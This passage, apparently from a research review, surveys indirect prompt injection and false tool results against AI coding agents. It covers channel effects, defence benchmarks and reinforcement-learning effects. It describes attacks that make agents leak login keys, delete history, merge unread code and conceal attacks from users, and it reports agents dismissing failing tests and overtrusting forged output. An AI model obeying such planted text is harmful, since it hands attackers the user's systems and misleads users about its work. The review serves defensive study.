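| Warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| Warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Forbidden actions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Forbidden actions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning barely helped Claude. The list stopped most attacks but also blocked much of the legitimate work. Neither model would add the company's own deployment key. GPT-5.4-mini completed none of the cache clean-ups, yet it still deleted its work history for the attacker in 53.3% of trials. The list made it refuse more often without helping it tell legitimate requests from attacks.

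A rule about types of action cannot separate attacks from legitimate requests, because adding a login key can be either, depending on whose key it is and who asked. The list blocked only the pointless repair without also blocking legitimate work, because the agent could rebuild the cache once, as a legitimate request would require, and refuse to do it 100 times. For the other attacks, Fu and colleagues suggest that the agent program should track which component a message came from and limit the actions that message can lead to, but they did not build such a system.

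### Documentation and data files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared many more channels in *Where You Inject Matters*. They built three sets of ten long tasks, covering coding, everyday tool use (email, banking, travel) and office work in applications such as Slack. They planted instructions in 36 locations across these tasks, from README files to hotel reviews. They kept the wording around the attacker's request the same everywhere and calculated success rates only from runs in which the agent read the text.

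They call the result the trust region effect. GPT-5.4 followed a planted instruction in a documentation file (a README or a to-do list) 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. The table shows its success rates for four of the seven goals in the coding tasks. The top row, the description of the agent's command tool, is included for reference and is not one of the 36 locations.

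| Where the agent read the text | List all project files | Add an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Write a discriminatory selection function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| To-do file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

The 2.6-fold difference comes mostly from the first two goals. For the discriminatory function, the order reversed and code files worked best, although the numbers are small. For the other three goals, no file worked more than 2% of the time. The user also asked the agent to skim the project's documentation before starting, which may have contributed to the difference. An agent might reasonably infer from this that the documentation contains things it should do.

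The most dangerous location varied between agents. In the everyday tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries. In the coding tasks, Gemini opened the two documentation files in fewer than 5% of runs, so an instruction planted in a README would rarely have reached it.

Guo and colleagues then examined the failed attacks in the everyday tasks. GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the planted instruction in 33.2% of them and carried on with its task in the other 66.8%. GPT-4o explicitly rejected it in only 0.7%. In most failed attacks, therefore, there is no sign that the agent recognised the attack. It may have treated the text as irrelevant, in which case the same text could work where it seems relevant.

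The 36 locations include no test output, compiler errors or logs. The study therefore shows that location matters for planted instructions in general, but provides little evidence about the channels agents use when training on execution feedback.

### Tool replies and rule files

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, compared a tool's description and its replies as channels for a planted instruction. They connected a malicious tool to six commercial agents, asked each to write a maze game, and tried to make the agent download and run a script. In one version, the tool's description contained the whole attack. In the other, the description was used only to get the agent to call the tool, and the tool's reply contained the harmful instruction.

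The version with a reply was usually much more successful. It worked in nine of ten attempts in Cursor with GPT-5 and in all ten in Cline with Claude Sonnet 4, while the description alone never worked in either. Xie and colleagues attribute this to tool replies being more prominent in the model's later reasoning. But the version with a reply also splits the attack into two stages and begins with a harmless one, so this comparison is weaker evidence of a channel effect than Fu and colleagues' comparison of byte-identical texts.

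The description alone failed, whereas Guo and colleagues' tool descriptions almost always worked, but the attacks had different goals. The closest match in their study was to make the agent fetch a page from the attacker's website and follow its instructions, which worked at most 3% of the time in any channel. Apparently an agent may follow an instruction to copy a file but not one from the same channel to run a stranger's program.

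In a 2026 revision, Xie and colleagues tested newer versions of the agent programs. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack's success rate fell from ten in ten to two in ten in Cursor and from seven in ten to zero in Claude Code. Both programs now give the model only the names of outside tools at first, so the text meant to persuade the agent to call the tool never reached the model. Cline had not made this change, and the attack still worked every time.

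The effect of software design is even clearer with rule files. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that automatically review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. An outsider can plant an instruction in a pull request's description or in a rule file among the proposed changes. In fourteen comparisons covering seven models and two goals, the same text worked every time in the rule file but only four times in the description.

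The review software loads the rule file as guidance from the project's owner before the review begins, even though the file came from the outsider whose code is under review. The model cannot tell that the owner did not write it. Its obedience therefore shows that the software mislabelled the text and that models give weight to an owner's guidance, as they should. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted the text in both places. Isbarov and colleagues caution that, with only five runs per case, zero successful attacks are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

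The benchmark *LivePI* (2026) also found that risk varied greatly across channels and that the same attack goal succeeded much more often in places that the system implicitly treats as carrying instructions.

### Why the success rates range from 0% to 95%

Guo and colleagues gave the same fixed text to several current agents. On the coding tasks, the text succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 0.6% against GPT-5.6, 12.2% against GPT-5.4 and 67.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first two figures make the problem look nearly solved, but Fu and colleagues' 94.8% makes agents look almost defenceless.

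Part of the gap comes from the text of the planted instruction. A model may resist a fixed template only because its developers trained it to recognise that template. Three standard templates never worked against GPT-5.4 in a set of 30 everyday cases. Guo and colleagues also tested texts from an attacker model they had trained only against the older GPT-4o. Planted in the same locations, these texts worked against GPT-5.4 in 33.3% of cases.

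Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a similar gap. Standard instructions planted in a web page worked 0% to 2% of the time against most of the models they tested, but 56% to 70% of the time when combined with fabricated reasoning in the style of the model's own. They conclude that current models resist planted instructions by matching them to memorized attack patterns rather than by identifying the text's source.

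The second difference is how well the text suits the situation. Fu and colleagues wrote their texts for the failing test, so the requested action looked like a step in the repair. The two studies are most alike when the instructions are planted in project files, and their results there are close, at 8.9% for GPT-5.4-mini in Fu and colleagues' document and 12.2% for GPT-5.4 across the coding files. The agreement could be partly luck, since the models, goals and wording differ, but it suggests that the very high rates depend on delivering a suitable text in a live reply.

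Newer models also tend to be more robust, but not all of them are. In the new version of Cline, Xie and colleagues' attack worked in all ten attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7, but it still worked every time with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fu and colleagues' main experiment used no model as recent as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, so their 94.8% is not an estimate for those models.

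Yin, Jin and colleagues trained attackers in stages against GPT-5.6-Luna and found that a near-zero attack success rate with a fixed planted instruction does not show that a model is safe.

Studies also count attempts differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including failed experiments, and most successes also required the agent's closing message to hide the attack from the user. Participants eventually succeeded against every model. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success, so a low success rate per attempt gives poor protection against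 an attacker who can keep trying.

None of these studies tested GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on a well-fitted planted instruction in a live reply from a failing service. That test would be the most informative one for current coding agents.

### Explanations other than trust

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they infer trust from behaviour and do not measure it inside the model. An agent could obey a reply more often than a document for several reasons other than trust.

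One possible explanation is recency, since a model may give more weight to text near the end of its prompt. In the everyday tasks, planted instructions worked against GPT-4o 51.2% of the time at the end of a document and 39.5% at the start. In the coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the difference was only 0.4 points. Guo and colleagues also ran one office task in all 24 possible reading orders. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the planted instruction first and 4.9% when it read it last, the opposite of a recency effect. Rates this low make the test weak, and the differences between the four office applications in the same runs were barely clearer than the difference between reading orders. Still, any recency effect in the study was far smaller than the 84-point gap between Fu and colleagues' document and reply with GPT-5.4-mini.

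Relevance to the current step probably explains more. The log was as passive as the document, but it concerned the failure the agent was working on, and the instruction planted in it succeeded four times as often with GPT-5.4-mini and 26 times as often with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Relevance could also explain why a request to write a discriminatory function succeeded most often in a code file. An agent guided by relevance would obey a document about the current failure as readily as the log, whereas an agent that trusts replies because they are replies would not.

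Agents may also have obeyed the planted instruction because it looked like the only way to continue. An agent that finds strange advice in a document can ignore it and carry on with the repair. In Fu and colleagues' reply condition, the agent's own request has just failed, and the text presents the attacker's action as the only next step. Xie and colleagues' tool reply similarly made the harmful command a condition for continuing. This explanation would fit the finding that when attacks fail, agents have mostly ignored them, since they can finish those tasks without the planted instruction. It would also mean that agents obey partly because they are trying to complete the task, which reinforcement learning rewards whether or not they trust their tools.

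The wording may matter because models identify a speaker partly by writing style. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four open-weight models to detect whether the model represents a text as coming from the user, from a tool or from its own reasoning. When text was written like a user's message but labeled as tool output, the classifiers identified it as the user's 76% to 88% of the time. In 1,000 attacks that framed the same command in different ways, the success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as the user's to 70% when it registered most strongly.

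Style alone cannot explain Fu and colleagues' result, because the text was the same in all three places. Labels cannot explain it either, because mini-swe-agent returns files, logs and service replies as command output. But text that reads like a failure message fits in a service reply and looks out of place in a document, which could have lowered the document's rate. Repetition may have added to the effect if the agent retried its request and received the message again.

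An experiment could separate most of these explanations by writing one text for a document and another for a failure message, then placing each in both channels. Half of the trials would also offer the agent an obvious legitimate repair. If agents trust replies as such, both texts should succeed more often in replies. If success depends on the match between text and channel, each text should do better in the channel it was written for. If agents obey because they see no other way to finish, the legitimate repair should remove most of the gap between channels.

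## False results without any instruction

When a false result contains no instruction, the agent continues its user's task using a wrong fact, so any harm comes from believing the observation. By contrast, an agent may obey a planted instruction for reasons other than trust.

A false result without any instruction is almost exactly the attack in a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), where the adversary changes the policy's observations but not its goal. The policy then takes an action that would have been right if the observation had been true. A planted instruction fits the SA-MDP less well because it is meant to replace the user's goal.

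### Why defences against instructions miss false data

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express the difference in a pair of formulas. Let *M* be the model's output, *I* its instructions, *T* the data that a tool generates itself (such as the name of a comment's author), *U* the data that outsiders can write (such as the comment), and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. A planted instruction succeeds if

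*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

so that the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction. Agent data injection succeeds if

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

so that the model treats the attacker's text as a fact supplied by the tool. The attacker lays out the text so that the model mistakes part of a comment for a separate record. A defence that keeps *A* out of *I* does nothing to keep it out of *T*.

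Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one case, the user asks the agent to apply only the fix that a project's maintainer recommends, and the agent mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's. This attack still includes a command, but the agent runs it because it believes the maintainer wrote it. In another case, the agent must review a proposed code change before merging it. The change's description imitates the record of a completed review, so the agent merges code it has never read. By default, all three programs ask for approval before running commands, but the explanation they showed the user was based on the same false data.

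They then ran 108 false-data attacks and 935 planted instructions against a GPT-5.2 agent on an extended version of AgentDojo. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under any defence, and 0.2% of the time with no added defence.

| Added defence | How it works | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Searches incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
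| Output check | Asks whether each action serves the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning first | Fixes the plan before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds a code to each field name that an attacker cannot predict | 28.7% |
| Two models | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| Action rules | Blocks actions that violate a written policy | 22.2% |
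| Strict data tracking | Labels each value with its origin and restricts its use | 0% |

The input filter caught 326 of the planted instructions and none of the false data. The output check failed because the agent's actions were consistent with the user's request, given the false data. Strict tracking stopped every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The planted instructions came from an existing benchmark, whereas the false-data attacks were new. Trained attackers also do much better than fixed templates against recent models. Still, the result shows that resistance to familiar planted instructions does not carry over to false data.

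The threat model also assumes that the tools and services are honest. If an attacker controls a whole test server, a forged report comes from the expected source, so a correct label of origin does not expose it.

### Search, sub-agents and code

Yang and colleagues measured how often 14 models pass on false results from three tools. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that summarises a document on request, and they replaced a main claim in its summary with a false one.

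For the code executor, they used 300 sums, each with a single operation, and replaced every number *o* in the program's output with either

*o′* = *s* · *o* · *r*  or  *o′* = *s* · *o* / *r*

where *r* lies between 1.01 and 2, and *s* is 1 or −1. Half of the false results therefore had the wrong sign. The same factor applied to every call on a given problem, so running the program again did not expose the error. But an agent that printed a number it already knew, such as 1, would have seen the factor immediately.

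The table gives averages over the 14 models. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

On the code executor, adoption rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Models adopted false results less often when the errors were easier to spot. They adopted 56.3% of false results with the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, and 57.1% of false results in logarithms but only 13.0% in addition. When *r* was between about 2 and 101, the average adoption rate fell to 24.5%, which is still high for errors of that size.

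The problem persists in somewhat more realistic tasks. On arithmetic word problems, seven models adopted 21.5% of the false results. On tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models got over 98% right when the tools returned correct results and between 20% and 26% right when both tools returned false ones.

Stronger models also adopt false search results. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 48.9% and 59.3%. Yang and colleagues did not test these four on the code executor, so the 35.5% is not an estimate for the models behind the best coding agents.

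### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false content in the user's message instead of in a tool's reply. The change made little difference for search results and summaries but a very large difference for code output.

| False content | Adopted from a tool | Adopted from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% |
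| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% |

Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions differ in tool access and interaction structure as well as in presentation, so the last row may be weaker evidence than it appears that agents trust execution feedback more than other text. The prompt in the tool condition told the agent to use the executor to solve the problem, while the agent in the user condition had no executor. The number in the tool condition was also the output of a program the agent had just written, while in the user condition it was a bare figure from someone else.

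Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In three small studies, Claude Opus 5 had to report the colour code assigned to a made-up item or abstain. In the first study, a wrong code appeared either in a tool result or in an earlier message from the assistant itself. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials with the tool result and in none of 22 with the assistant's message. When the record was marked as unchecked, the model still adopted the code in 15 of 24 trials. In a preregistered repeat four days later, it did so in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and again in none with the assistant's message.

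For a fairer comparison, the third study had the user announce two records in advance, one from a tool and one in plain text, and tell the model to inspect both. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did. So the tool result had no measurable advantage over text that the user had presented as a source. Both rates were so close to the maximum that the study could not have detected a small advantage for the plain text either.

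Bronder points out that adopting the code may be competent work, since nothing in the conversation suggested it was wrong. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code.

The two sets of results are compatible. Claude had no way to work out a colour code, and the models in the search and summary tests often did not know the answer either. They relied on whatever source the task provided, and gave a tool's reply no special status. The tool made a difference with the sums, most of which the models could do themselves. This suggests that having an executor leads a model to delegate the calculation, rather than to rank tool output above all other text.

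### Noticing the error and reporting it anyway

Delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because some models did work out the right answer. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that preceded wrong answers taken from the code executor. Qwen3-235B-Think's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of these cases and contained the correct value in 64.2%. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-Think, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0%. The conflict label also covers doubts about rounding or formatting, so the figures for the correct value are stronger evidence.

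The GPT models mentioned the correct value in less than 1% of cases, but their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence of which models noticed the false results more often. Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of final answers with false content included a warning to the user about the tool, and most of those warnings came from one model.

The models' internal activity also differs between true and false results. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three open-weight models just after the code executor's first reply, using only runs in which the model accepted the result. The classifiers separated true from false results with scores of 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many of the false results had a reversed sign or were far too large, so the classifiers may have detected implausible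 numbers rather than a judgement by the model that the tool was wrong.

Pushing Qwen3-30B's activations mildly in the direction associated with false results reduced its adoption of those results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when given them from 23% to 29%, without lowering its accuracy when the tool's output was genuine. The strongest push reduced adoption to 3%, but the model then solved only 10% of problems with genuine output. A prompt that told models to verify conflicting results by a different method was safer. It reduced average adoption of false code output from 40.2% to 30.4% and left accuracy with genuine output unchanged.

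### Training against false search results

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce adoption by further training, using only web search. They compared four methods on three models:

- imitation of successful runs with accurate search results;
- the same, with added examples of resisting false results;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers to the same false result and trains it to prefer the one that resists;
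- GRPO, with a reward for correct answers after both accurate and false results.

The table shows the change in adoption rate in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 | +12.1 | −6.1 |
| Imitation with resistance | −4.5 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| DPO | −4.8 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −2.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 |

GRPO raised adoption in two of the three models, but the 95% interval for each of the three changes includes zero, so they could be due to chance. Accuracy with honest search results barely changed. Imitation did more damage. Its simpler form lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with honest results by about 11 points.

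The GRPO run tested reinforcement learning as a remedy, with false results in half of the training prompts. Ordinary training on code uses mostly truthful feedback, so the GRPO row is not evidence that reinforcement learning makes agents more trusting. The run was also short, at 226 updates, and each attempt began after a fixed search result. If every source supports the same wrong answer and the model does not know the right one, all of its attempts fail and receive equal rewards, and GRPO cannot learn from a group of equal rewards. A remedy probably needs tasks in which the agent can discover the truth.

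### False feedback compared with none

A high adoption rate does not show whether the agent would have done better without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the agent's prompt, available actions and step limit fixed and varying only whether the tool returned accurate evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The main tasks were HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, and FEVER, which requires judging whether a claim is true. A small pilot used a calculator on school mathematics problems.

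| Task and model | Accurate feedback | No feedback | Misleading feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, scores were lower with misleading feedback than with no feedback.

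The search results in the last column were paragraphs about something else, so they are not quite false results in the sense used here. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps on average, so it seems to have kept searching until it ran out of steps rather than accepting the results. The calculator pilot is closer to a false result in this sense, because it changed whole-number results by about 10% and returned the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated the calculation. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

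Qwen2.5-7B largely recovered from a misleading first search when later searches were accurate, scoring 39.1 on HotpotQA, close to its score with accurate feedback throughout. A filter that compared repeated searches rejected nearly all of the misleading evidence for the same model, but this helped less than one might hope because the agent then had to answer from memory, which was poor. Runs in which the agent hedged more in the first step failed more often.

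Persistent errors give an agent a chance to learn that a tool is unreliable, but an attacker can prevent this by making the tool behave well at first. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST-BENCH, a set of 1,970 episodes in which an unfamiliar tool gives plausible replies to three trial calls and becomes harmful only when the final call meets a hidden condition. Matched safe episodes look similar but lack the danger. The benchmark tests defences that decide whether to allow the final call, so it does not measure how often such tools deceive agents.

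The score is 100 − 2*a* − 1.5*b*, with a minimum of zero, where *a* is the percentage of harmful calls the defence allows and *b* is the percentage of harmless calls it blocks. Language models used as judges without special training scored zero. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of the trial calls and the final call allowed 4.2% of harmful calls and blocked 5.0% of harmless ones, for an average score of 84.2. On episodes unlike those in training, the method's score fell to 56.9. A tool's good record is therefore weak evidence of safety when an attacker can choose when to attack.

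### How much an honest test tells the agent

None of these experiments gave a coding agent a forged test result during a repair. Such an experiment will need a baseline with real test results, because agents often submit wrong code even after the tests have passed.

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features to develop over a total of 263 stages. The agents wrote and ran their own tests and never saw the hidden tests that graded each stage. In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. About 35% of all stages therefore ended with a passing self-test but code that failed these hidden tests, with no attacker involved.

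By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that a final pass was only about 1.1 times as likely when the code was right as when it was wrong. The tests may still have helped during the work, since agents usually keep editing until their tests pass, which leaves mostly faults the tests cannot detect. But an attacker who forges a pass in this setting may add few errors to those agents already make. The damage should be greater when the tests come from someone else and are good enough to catch faults the agent misses.

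The agents treated failures differently. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, they dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present. They had first checked by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321. Many dismissals may have been correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failure passed the hidden tests. Still, the agents seem to accept passing results and explain away failing ones, which would make forged passes more dangerous than forged failures.

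### When deference is rational

A calculator is more reliable than mental arithmetic, so an agent that gets a different answer from its calculator should normally suspect itself. Suppose the agent's own answer is right with probability *p*, the tool is wrong with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the tool is right rather than the agent are

(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) : *qp*

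The tool is more likely to be right than the agent whenever it makes fewer errors, which means *q* < 1 − *p*. The 14 models solved 85.3% of the sums unaided. If a code executor is wrong once in 500 runs, the odds favour it by about 86 to 1. If an attacker forges 20% of its results, the agent should trust its own answer. As in the earlier example with failing tests, the agent may not be able to tell from a single report which situation it is in.

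This weakens the most striking figure in the study by Yang and colleagues, the 33.5% override rate. The rate covers sums that the researchers know the model can solve, but the model may be unable to distinguish these from the sums it gets wrong. If it is right 85% of the time and all the evidence available to it suggests that the executor is nearly perfect, deferring to the executor is sensible even when the executor turns out to be wrong.

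Some of the behaviour is harder to defend. The models almost never got additions wrong on their own, so a contradictory result should have made them suspect the executor, which they could have checked with one short program. They still adopted 13.0% of the false results. They also adopted 12.6% of search results that gave the answer to a completely different question, such as the number 11 as the German chancellor. A model that notices a conflict has no good reason to hide it from the user, whichever answer it chooses.

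Deference becomes overreliance when the agent already has good evidence against a result, or when the expected harm from being wrong outweighs the effort of checking. It is usually rational for a coding agent to accept an ordinary test report, but not to deploy a payment system on the strength of one report if it could run the same tests on a machine the attacker cannot reach. The same standard applies to Fu and colleagues' backend, where it was reasonable to believe that a request had failed but not to send away a login key.

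In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a trained classifier that predicts a research paper's subject from its place in a citation network. An agent running Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the classifier at least 97.6% of the time, even though the classifier's accuracy ranged from about 30% to 71% across parts of the network. Larger models in this family deferred more than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Someone who knew which available method was right for each paper could have beaten the agent by 12 to 22 percentage points, but this comparison relies on hindsight and can make the agent's deference look worse than it was.

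However, the agent could not have closed most of that gap. Wang and Vemuri searched for rules for deciding when to distrust the classifier, using information available at the time, such as its confidence and the labels of neighbouring papers. The best rules recovered only between a sixth and a third of the possible gain. But in 83% of cases the agent made a single call, read the predicted subject and stopped, without requesting a second score meant to flag likely errors. Its prompt included an instruction to consult its tools, and it had five calls left.

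## Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

The most direct test would expose one coding model to the same attacker-controlled observations after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have done this. Fu and colleagues, who found the largest gap between channels, tested finished models from different companies. The closest evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons on other tasks, which have mixed results, and from large comparisons of finished models.

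### Inserted tasks before and after reinforcement learning

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, compared published versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They inserted an unrelated task, such as a sum or a logic puzzle, into the user's prompt and measured accuracy on mathematics problems and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

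The paper's text reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on clean prompts and lowered it on prompts with an inserted task, but its table shows the opposite. In all ten attacked conditions, the column labelled as reinforcement-trained has the higher accuracy, for example 9.7% against 0.7% on the knowledge test with an inserted sum. Swapping the two labels would make the table match the text, so a labelling error is likely, but the result deserves little weight until someone reruns the experiment. The inserted task also came in the user's prompt, not through a tool.

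### Agents that follow a redirection

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, starting both from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one copy to imitate correct tool use and another with GRPO, using comparable amounts of compute, until both did well on simple questions about places and calculations in a synthetic sandbox. Then they changed what the tools returned. In one test, a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete and named a replacement.

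The reinforcement-trained agent switched to the new tool. The supervised agent tended to treat the reply as confirmation that its call had worked, made up a result and continued with its original plan. Lv and colleagues suspect that clean examples teach an agent to disregard feedback, because the feedback in them always confirms the plan, whereas reinforcement learning penalises an agent for ignoring an error.

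Their figures for the starting model complicate this account. The redirection lowered the supervised agent's accuracy by 48.2 points after 200 training steps and 45.3 points after 800, but it lowered the starting model's accuracy by only 8.5 points. Reinforcement learning may have preserved the model's existing responsiveness to feedback, while imitation destroyed it. But when Lv and colleagues altered the feedback in 30% of the supervised examples and showed the correct response, the drop after 800 steps was only 3.2 points. An agent can apparently learn to respond to feedback by either method, as long as the feedback in training sometimes changes what it should do.

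An attacker could exploit the same responsiveness. A redirection is text in an observation that tells the agent to do something its user did not ask for. Following it counts as adapting in this sandbox, where the text is genuine, but as a compromise if the text is an instruction planted by an attacker. Fu and colleagues' malicious backend worked in much this way, by reporting a failure and offering the attacker's action as the next step. The supervised agent might have resisted that backend, but only by ignoring true and false feedback alike, which is how the policy that always stays resists the adversary in the three-state example.

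A second test suggests another way reinforcement learning could cause the same vulnerability. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the supervised agent answered as if no error had occurred. The RL-trained agent usually acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then invented an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution. An agent trained this way might take any next step suggested in a failure message, even if it does not trust the message's source.

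These experiments did not include an attacker, and the supervised agent's collapse may be specific to small models and narrow training data. However, *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Server errors and malformed replies cut a supervised 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.598 to about 0.02, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost far less.

### Agents that overrule their tools

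*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji et al., 2026) found that models trained to solve problems with a code executor often do not defer to it. This suggests that practice with honest execution feedback does not produce general trust. The study used an automated audit of more than 32,000 cases to examine open models that had learned by reinforcement learning to use Python for mathematics. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the executor's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model kept to its reasoning. For every combination of four models and four datasets, the model had ignored a correct executor output in at least 15% of the errors.

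These percentages cover only wrong answers. A model that deferred to a correct result would usually have answered correctly and dropped out of the sample, so the audit does not measure how often the models defer overall. It also does not compare them with the same models before reinforcement learning. Still, Xu and colleagues raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points largely by telling each model to accept the executor's result whenever the model had written the code with high confidence. These models evidently trusted an honest tool too little. The models that Yang, Song and colleagues tested adopted 35.5% of false executor results, so models can trust this kind of tool too much as well as too little.

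### A cue that the reward never mentioned

The best controlled evidence that reinforcement learning can increase dependence on something an attacker might write comes from fact-checking. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim, several passages of evidence, and a label for each source rating its trustworthiness as high, low or unknown. They assumed an attacker who can change the labels but not the passages. Their test swaps the high and low labels and checks whether the model's verdict changes. They argue that the verdict should stay the same, because the evidence is the same and the model can express doubt about a source by lowering its stated confidence or asking for another search.

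Two sizes of Qwen3 were trained with GRPO for 25 steps. The reward covered the format, the verdict and the citation of evidence, but not trust. The flip rate is the share of cases in which swapping the labels changes the verdict, counted only where the model was confident before or after the swap.

| Model and setting | Flip rate before GRPO | Flip rate after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, main setting | 10.5% | 15.0% |
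| 4 billion parameters, main setting | 7.6% | 8.9% |

For the larger model, the rate rose by 1.9 to 6.8 points across all six combinations of dataset and prompt, and it rose in all five training runs. The model's accuracy in the main setting fell only slightly, from 67.0% to 65.1%, so a change in skill does not explain the result. For the smaller model, the change in the rate ranged from −1.5 to +1.3 points.

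The training data may explain this. Every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the label helped to predict the reward even though the reward did not refer to it. This resembles the argument that honest test output teaches a model to trust it. But the results only partly fit this explanation. If the model had learned that low trust means false, lowering the labels should have changed more verdicts from true to false. Instead, complete reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the confident cases, and the whole increase in changed verdicts came from switches to or from "not enough information". Some people would call such a switch reasonable caution about a dubious source.

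A source label is also a much simpler cue than a test report, and 25 steps is a very short run. Yang, Song and colleagues found no clear effect of GRPO on whether models adopted false search results, though half of their training prompts contained false results, which should have discouraged the models from trusting them.

### Search training and harmful requests

Reinforcement learning could also make agents easier to attack by weakening what they learned in other training. Before or during training on tool use, developers also teach models to refuse harmful requests and to rank instructions by source. If the tool-use training rewards only task success, it does not penalize a model for losing these behaviors.

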